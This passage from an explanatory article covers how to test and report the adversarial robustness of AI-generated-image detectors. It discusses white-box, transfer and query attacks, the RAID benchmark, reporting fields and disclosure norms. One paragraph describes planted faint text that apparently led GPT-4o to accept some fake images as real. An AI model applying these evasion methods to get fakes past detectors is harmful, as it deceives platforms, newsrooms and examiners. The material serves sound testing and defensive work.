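can change that verdict. Here σ is the size of the noise, p is the chance that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict, and Φ⁻¹ converts this chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p at 99%, the limit is about 0.58. It applies to attackers with and without the parameters, so within it the distinction between white-box and black-box no longer matters.

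For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.58 is nearly six times the ℓ2 distance of 0.1 at which Wang's detector caught only 0.1% of fakes. But spread over every colour value, it allows a change of only about 0.4/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255. The smoothing noise is about 64/255 and may hide the faint traces that detectors look for. A tester should therefore first measure how well the smoothed detector works on unattacked files, because a guarantee that the verdict won't change is of little use if the verdict is often wrong.

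Combining detectors helps most when a perturbation that fools one leaves the others unaffected. Adding autoencoders did not protect the reconstruction-based detectors, because the perturbations transferred from one autoencoder to another. Detectors with different designs should do better against an attacker who doesn't have access to all of them, but an attacker who does can compute a single perturbation against the whole set. Combining detectors can also increase false positives. If a platform flags any image that either of two detectors labels fake, and each wrongly flags 5% of photographs, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

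Semantic detectors rely more on what an image depicts than on faint pixel patterns. In *Nearly Solved?*, a course paper from Tel Aviv University, Levy and Liebmann (2024) tested whether this makes them harder to attack. They ran the same query attack, with a budget of 10/255 and about 1,000 queries, on Cavia's patch detector and on a detector built on CLIP. Both detectors had to identify frames from manipulated face videos.

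| | Patch detector | CLIP-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fakes caught before the attack | 67% | 62% |
| Detected fakes that the attack got through | 70% | 30% |
| Fakes caught after the attack | 20% | 43% |

The CLIP-based detector withstood the attack better, but it performed poorly even before the attack. RAID's leave-one-out tests give the opposite ranking, with Cavia's detector the most resistant of the seven and the CLIP-based ones among the weakest. The surrogates probably explain the difference, since RAID's pool contained other CLIP-based detectors but no other patch detector, and a query attack uses no surrogates. White-box attacks defeat CLIP-based detectors completely in both RAID and Musso's tests, so any advantage depends on what the attacker doesn't have access to.

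Levy and Liebmann also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether each image was real or fake. On a harder set of face swaps, it reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the CLIP-based detector and 0.49 for the patch detector. They then added faint text to each image that looked like a file path from a collection of authentic pictures. With the text added, GPT-4o missed 6.6% of the fakes it had previously detected. They didn't adjust the text in response to the model's answers, so the low rate is weak evidence of how a more persistent attacker would do. They suggest combining semantic detectors with pixel-level ones, which faint text should hardly affect, but they did not test the combination.

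### Who moves first

An attack can be computed on a detector's parameters only after the detector exists. Carlini and Farid write that the defender usually releases a detector first and the forger responds. This order favors the forger, who needs only one attack to succeed, while the defender has to stop them all. If the forger publishes first, the defender can study the method and adjust.

Whether forgers or defenders benefit depends on the timescale. Over months or years, defenders learn how forgers work and can find old fakes. But Carlini and Farid put the half-life of a tweet at minutes, so a fake can do most of its damage before anyone improves the detector.

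Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order matters so much. If a forger's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, it keeps producing the same kind of file, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. But a forger who recomputes the attack after every update to the model produces no fixed kind of file for the defender to train on.

The same reasoning applies to public test sets. RAID's attacked images are fixed, so a developer can train a detector on them and then do well on RAID. That result would show that the detector resists those existing attacks, but it would reveal little about how the detector handles a forger who adapts to it. The tester therefore needs to know what the developer trained on and should compute fresh attacks.

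### A platform, a newsroom and a forensic examiner

A social media platform faces many attackers, who can upload repeatedly and see what gets removed. It can keep its detector private, limit uploads and replace the model. For everyday planning, the black-box results at the platform's own threshold and after its own compression are the most relevant. The white-box result indicates how bad a leak of the detector would be, which helps the platform decide whether to keep a second, unrelated detector in reserve.

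The detector is also only one part of a platform's defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as having four layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so attackers get little feedback. A query test that gives the attacker an exact score within a second would overstate the threat to a system like that.

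A newsroom usually checks one important file with a tool that anyone can download or buy, and whoever made the file may have tested it on the same tool first. The white-box result applies if the tool can be downloaded, while the query and transfer results apply if it is a paid service.

The effect on a newsroom's judgement can be large. Suppose an editor thinks a picture is equally likely to be fake or authentic, and the tool catches 90% of unattacked fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic photographs. The table gives the chance that the picture is fake after the tool has labelled it real, assuming that anyone who faked it also attacked it.

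| Attack success on fakes the tool would have caught | Chance that a picture called "real" is fake |
|---|---|
| No attack | 10% |
| 35% | 30% |
| 54% | 38% |
| 98% | 51% |

At 98%, the editor knows no more than before the check. Carlini and Farid warn that a deployed detector can be worse than none in such cases, because its verdict makes a fake more credible. The newsroom would do better to find out who took the picture and where it first appeared.

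A forensic examiner has more time and can compare several methods, but may have to disclose them, for instance to the opposing expert in a court case. Someone who learns which tool the examiner uses can then prepare a file for it, so the white-box result is the safer guide for evidence that surfaces after the disclosure. For older evidence, the examiner can check whether the file predates the detector. If an independent archive holds an identical copy from before the detector existed, nobody can have computed an attack on that detector, and the only possible attack is one that transfers from an earlier detector.

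## What a robustness report should state

A platform, a newsroom and a forensic examiner may each need a different result from the same test. They can find the right one only if the tester publishes the conditions behind every result. The table lists twelve things to state alongside the results, and its last column shows whether Carlini and colleagues' 2019 evaluation checklist also includes each one.

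| Field | What to state | Why readers need it | In the 2019 checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and threshold | Version, training data, preprocessing, and the score that counts as "fake" | Retraining raised the AUC of Wang's detector on RAID's images from 0.46 to 0.99 | In part |
| Clean performance | AUC and both error rates on unattacked files | A poor result after the attack may only reflect a poor detector | Yes |
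| Direction of error | Separate rates for fakes accepted and photographs flagged | One error can be much easier to cause than the other | In part |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which of the parameters, backbone, training data and defences the attacker knows | "Black-box" covers very different attackers | Yes |
| Surrogates | Their names, and any backbone, design or training data they share with the target | Changing the surrogate can change the success rate from 4% to 99% | In part |
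| Queries | The limit per file, the kind of answer, and success at several limits | Readers can look up the limit that applies to their own service | In part |
| Algorithm | Attack, number and size of steps, starting points and stopping rule | A badly configured attack makes a weak detector look robust | Yes |
| Budget and distortion | The norm, the limit, and the measured change to the final file | A budget doesn't show how much worse the image looks | In part |
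| File processing | The saved format, and results for attacked and unattacked files after the same processing | Saving can erase an attack, and compression can harm the detector by itself | No |
| Sample and uncertainty | Number of files of each kind, raw counts and intervals | Catching none of 50 fakes is compatible with a true rate of 7% | No |
| Controls | Random noise of the same size, and the same attack on an undefended detector | They separate the attack's effect from ordinary damage and from faulty code | In part |
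| Attacks not tried | A list, with reasons | Readers may assume that the detector passed a test nobody ran | No |

The fields marked "No" and the forensic details in the fields marked "In part" are a synthesis of the forensic tests described so far. They don't come from an official standard.

### The minimum set

Most of these fields take only a line to fill in. The experiments take longer, so a tester with limited time should start with the ones that readers can't do without:

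- **Clean results** on the same files that the tester later attacks.
- **An adaptive white-box attack** on the whole detector, including its preprocessing and any defence.
- **A transfer attack from named surrogates**, including the closest relative of the target that the tester can obtain.
- **A query attack**, if outsiders can see the detector's scores or verdicts. A platform that removes flagged uploads is revealing its verdicts even if it never shows a score.

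The white-box attack gives the worst case, the transfer attack covers outsiders who cannot see the classifier's results, and the query attack covers outsiders who can see them but have no good surrogate model. A laboratory that never shows its results to anyone who might be preparing a fake can leave out the query attack if it explains why.

A report is more useful if it also includes a range of budgets, a second transfer algorithm, an attack designed to survive compression, a reusable patch and a viewing test with people. The easiest addition is a file with every image's scores before and after each attack. Readers can use those scores to choose their own threshold, compute the AUC against untouched photographs, and check whether two attacks succeed on the same images.

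Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, rather than a long table of untuned ones. Listing many similar attacks adds little. One of their examples of a similar attack is the Basic Iterative Method, which differs from PGD mainly in lacking a random start.

### When the detector is a closed service

An outside tester can't run a white-box attack on a commercial service, so the report should list the white-box result as "not possible" to keep readers from mistaking the gap for a pass. At minimum, such a report should include clean results and the results of a transfer attack and a query attack, together with the date, version and raw answers recorded during the test.

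A failed transfer attack on a closed service is hard to interpret because the files may not transfer to any detector. The tester can check this by running the same files on an open detector that wasn't used to make them. In the commercial trial by Eddoubi and colleagues, every attacked fake got past Sightengine, so a general failure to transfer can't explain HIVE's better result.

Query attacks on a service need thousands of similar uploads, which an operator could take for abuse. The tester should ask for permission first. If the operator refuses, the report should give that as the reason the test is missing.

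The operator can supply the missing white-box results without publishing the detector's parameters, either by running the attack in-house or by giving an independent tester confidential access. The operator should also explain what protection remains if someone obtains the model. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a secret, but only if the owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A detector's parameters don't clearly meet either condition.

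### The 2019 checklist and official guidance

Carlini and colleagues sort their recommendations into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. They count leaving out clean results or adaptive attacks as a severe flaw. They list transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks under common pitfalls, mainly as a way to find out whether a defence has only hidden its gradients. Both kinds of attack belong in the minimum set for forensic detectors because outsiders can carry them out without the detector's parameters, which they usually don't have.

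The checklist covers white-box tests of defences for classifiers in general. A model that withstands every white-box attack within given limits also withstands every black-box attack within them, so the checklist has little need to include query limits or the version of a commercial service. It also has no particular need to include a false positive rate, except for defences that can reject an input, for which it recommends an ROC curve.

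"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls its checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and asks readers not to follow them mechanically. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models were among the strongest defences known in 2019, yet their paper doesn't satisfy every item. The same caution applies to the twelve fields, because a tester could fill in all of them for a badly chosen attack.

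If a later attack has lowered an earlier defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues recommend citing the 80% figure. A developer who compares a new detector with an old one should likewise use the strongest known attack on each.

NIST's taxonomy is the main official guidance here. According to Vassilev and colleagues, its terms are meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language, so it isn't a reporting template. A tester can use the terms to describe the attacker's knowledge, as long as the report also lists what the attacker knew, because forensic papers use "white-box" more loosely than NIST does. The tester should cite the edition and date, because NIST's page records a corrected PDF in April 2025 and a further error, found in June, that is to be corrected in a later revision.

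### A completed example

The table fills in the fields for RAID's retrained Wang detector at a budget of 16/255, using Eddoubi and colleagues' published results. The first row gives the results.

| Field | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Results, as AUC | Clean 0.99; white-box 0.00; single surrogates 0.01 to 0.95; six surrogates together 0.26 | Detection before and after the attack at a fixed false positive rate |
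| Detector and threshold | ResNet-50, retrained on images from D³, the collection behind RAID | A calibrated threshold and a version number |
| Clean performance | AUC 0.99, accuracy 99% | Separate error rates for fakes and photographs |
| Direction of error | Attacks on both fakes and photographs, combined in one AUC | A separate result for each |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access for the white-box attack; no access to the target for transfer | – |
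| Surrogates | Six named detectors, including Corvi's modified version of Wang's design | A joint attack without Corvi's detector |
| Queries | None | A query attack |
| Algorithm | PGD, 10 steps of about 7.7/255, starting from the unaltered image | – |
| Budget and distortion | ℓ∞ limit of 16/255; mean SSIM 0.63 and LPIPS 0.24 on the released images | Distortion for the attacks on this particular detector |
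| File processing | Transfer results after JPEG, mirroring, shrinking and cropping | Unattacked files after the same processing; a PNG test of this detector |
| Sample and uncertainty | 1,000 photographs and 4,000 fakes | Intervals for the AUCs |
| Controls | Random noise, averaged over seven detectors | The noise result for this detector |
| Attacks not tried | Reasons for omitting attacks that survive processing and attacks that train a network to remove a generator's traces | Any discussion of query attacks |

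Ten steps can be too few for a white-box attack, but here the AUC had already fallen to 0.00, so a longer run could hardly have changed the result. The missing threshold matters more because the attack changed both fakes and photographs, and the AUC therefore doesn't show how many attacked fakes a platform would catch at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of untouched photographs. Anyone with the individual scores could calculate this number without running a new attack.

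Two other transfer attacks reduced the AUC below 0.26. Using Corvi's detector as the only surrogate reduced it to 0.01, and the Common Weakness Attack on the same six surrogates reduced it by 95.0%, to about 0.05. Someone comparing a new detector with Wang's should cite these figures as well. For example, a new detector that kept an AUC of 0.20 under the Common Weakness Attack would look worse than Wang's when compared with the 0.26, but better when compared with the 0.05.

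With a sample this large, the 0.26 has a 95% margin of about ±0.02 by a standard approximation, which treats the images as independent even though four of the fakes were generated from each photograph's caption. Eddoubi and colleagues repeated the attack from three random starting points on 1,000 images and got an average AUC of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The three random starts gave similar results, but all of them seem to give a weaker attack than starting from the unaltered image. The choice of images could explain part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.33, since the margin for the smaller sample is about ±0.04. A reader who saw only "0.33 ± 0.01" would be too confident about the detector's AUC under this kind of attack.

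An independent tester would have to rerun the attack to check the 0.26, because the public RAID release leaves out the images made for this detector with the other six.

### Wording a claim

A claim about these results should name the attacker, the limit and the measure:

> At a perturbation limit of 16/255, PGD with access to the detector's parameters lowered the detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.00. Without that access, PGD lowered the AUC to between 0.01 and 0.95, depending on the surrogates. The results include neither a query attack nor a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

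One successful attack is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable under the stated conditions, but a finite list of failed attacks can't show that it is robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defender has to show that no attack works. A tester can therefore write only that the detector "withstood" the particular attacks tried.

*Ghosts Beneath Textures* (July 2026) gives a useful scope statement for DTS-Det, a detector that looks for relations between textures in different parts of an image. The attacker in its tests may know common detector designs and build surrogate models, but can't see the target's parameters, gradients, training data or outputs. The paper limits its robustness claims to transfer attacks, regenerating the image with another model, and ordinary processing such as compression. It explicitly excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised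 against DTS-Det.

The rest of the paper is less careful. It calls the RAID attacks "adaptive", although Eddoubi's group computed them without DTS-Det. The results section gives an accuracy of 94.1% on unattacked RAID images, 88.1% at 8/255, 78.4% at 16/255 and 81.6% at 32/255. The abstract reports only the 88.1% and the introduction only the 81.6%, so neither gives the lowest figure. Both also call their figures detection rates, although they are accuracies on a mixture of fakes and photographs.

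With fixed attack files, accuracy can rise from 78.4% at 16/255 to 81.6% at 32/255 because the perturbations target other detectors. But an attacker allowed a change of 32/255 could also submit the 16/255 version, so the relevant accuracy for that attacker is at most about 78.4%.

Raw counts would help too. The paper reports testing on 1,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs, with an accuracy of 94.1% and an F1 score of 91.9% on the unattacked set. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged files that are fake. With 1,000 images of each kind, 94.1% accuracy means 118 errors, and F1 must lie between 93.7% and 94.4% however the errors divide between the two classes. The reported F1 is below that range, so the actual test set may have been unbalanced, or the published figures may be averages over several groups of images. The number of correct and incorrect verdicts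 in each class would resolve the discrepancy.

A larger gap is that none of RAID's seven surrogates uses SigLIP2 or DINOv3, the two public backbones that DTS-Det builds on with lightweight adjustments to each. Musso's group found that an attacker who knows a detector's backbone can do almost as well as one with full access, so a test without a related surrogate may make DTS-Det look stronger than it is.

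The DTS-Det paper already includes a suitable surrogate, a baseline that combines SigLIP2 and DINOv3 without the texture component and reached 89.1% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark. When a defence adds layers to a baseline model, Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the baseline and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the defence. This attack would arguably fall within the DTS-Det paper's scope, since the attacker in its tests may build surrogates from common designs.

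The published evidence therefore supports a claim such as this:

> DTS-Det classified 94.1% of unattacked RAID images correctly. After transfer attacks, it classified 88.1% correctly at 8/255, 78.4% at 16/255 and 81.6% at 32/255. None of the surrogates used DTS-Det's backbones. The tests did not include query attacks or attacks that use DTS-Det's parameters.

### Publishing the attack material

Carlini and Farid published their attacks on forensic classifiers to warn against a false sense of security. They withheld the source code to make the attacks harder to repurpose, "however marginally".

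In a checklist published a year before Carlini and Farid's paper, Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers release the code for any new attack, along with the defence's code and trained model. They argue that even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors, which other people are much more likely to find if they can run the code. Researchers who in 2018 tested nine defences accepted at ICLR reported that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Because Carlini and Farid did not release their code, readers can't rerun the experiment to find out why their paper gives two different figures for the sensitivity of Wang's detector.

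Eddoubi and colleagues released RAID's attacked images together with the originals. They acknowledge that a forger could misuse the method, but argue that it gives forgers nothing new and that the release mainly helps developers. The release also saves testers from retraining the detectors, which took up to 18 hours each on four A100 processors, and from running the ensemble attack, which took another eight hours on one. Testing a new detector on the released images takes less than an hour.

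Publishing attacked images helps a forger less than publishing working attack code. A forger can recover the perturbation by subtracting the original image from its attacked copy, but that perturbation was fitted to one image and may do little for another. With the code, the forger can hide any picture from the detector. But withholding the code gains little when the attack is ordinary PGD, because public software already includes PGD and a competent programmer can connect it to an open detector.

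A reasonable default is to publish the attacked test images, all settings and the individual scores, but to share new attack code with independent testers first if it works against a detector in use. If the test concerns a named service, the operator should get the results before the public, with a publication date fixed in advance so that it can't delay release indefinitely. The case for withholding material is strongest for a universal patch or a generator setting that defeats a deployed detector, since anyone can reuse it.
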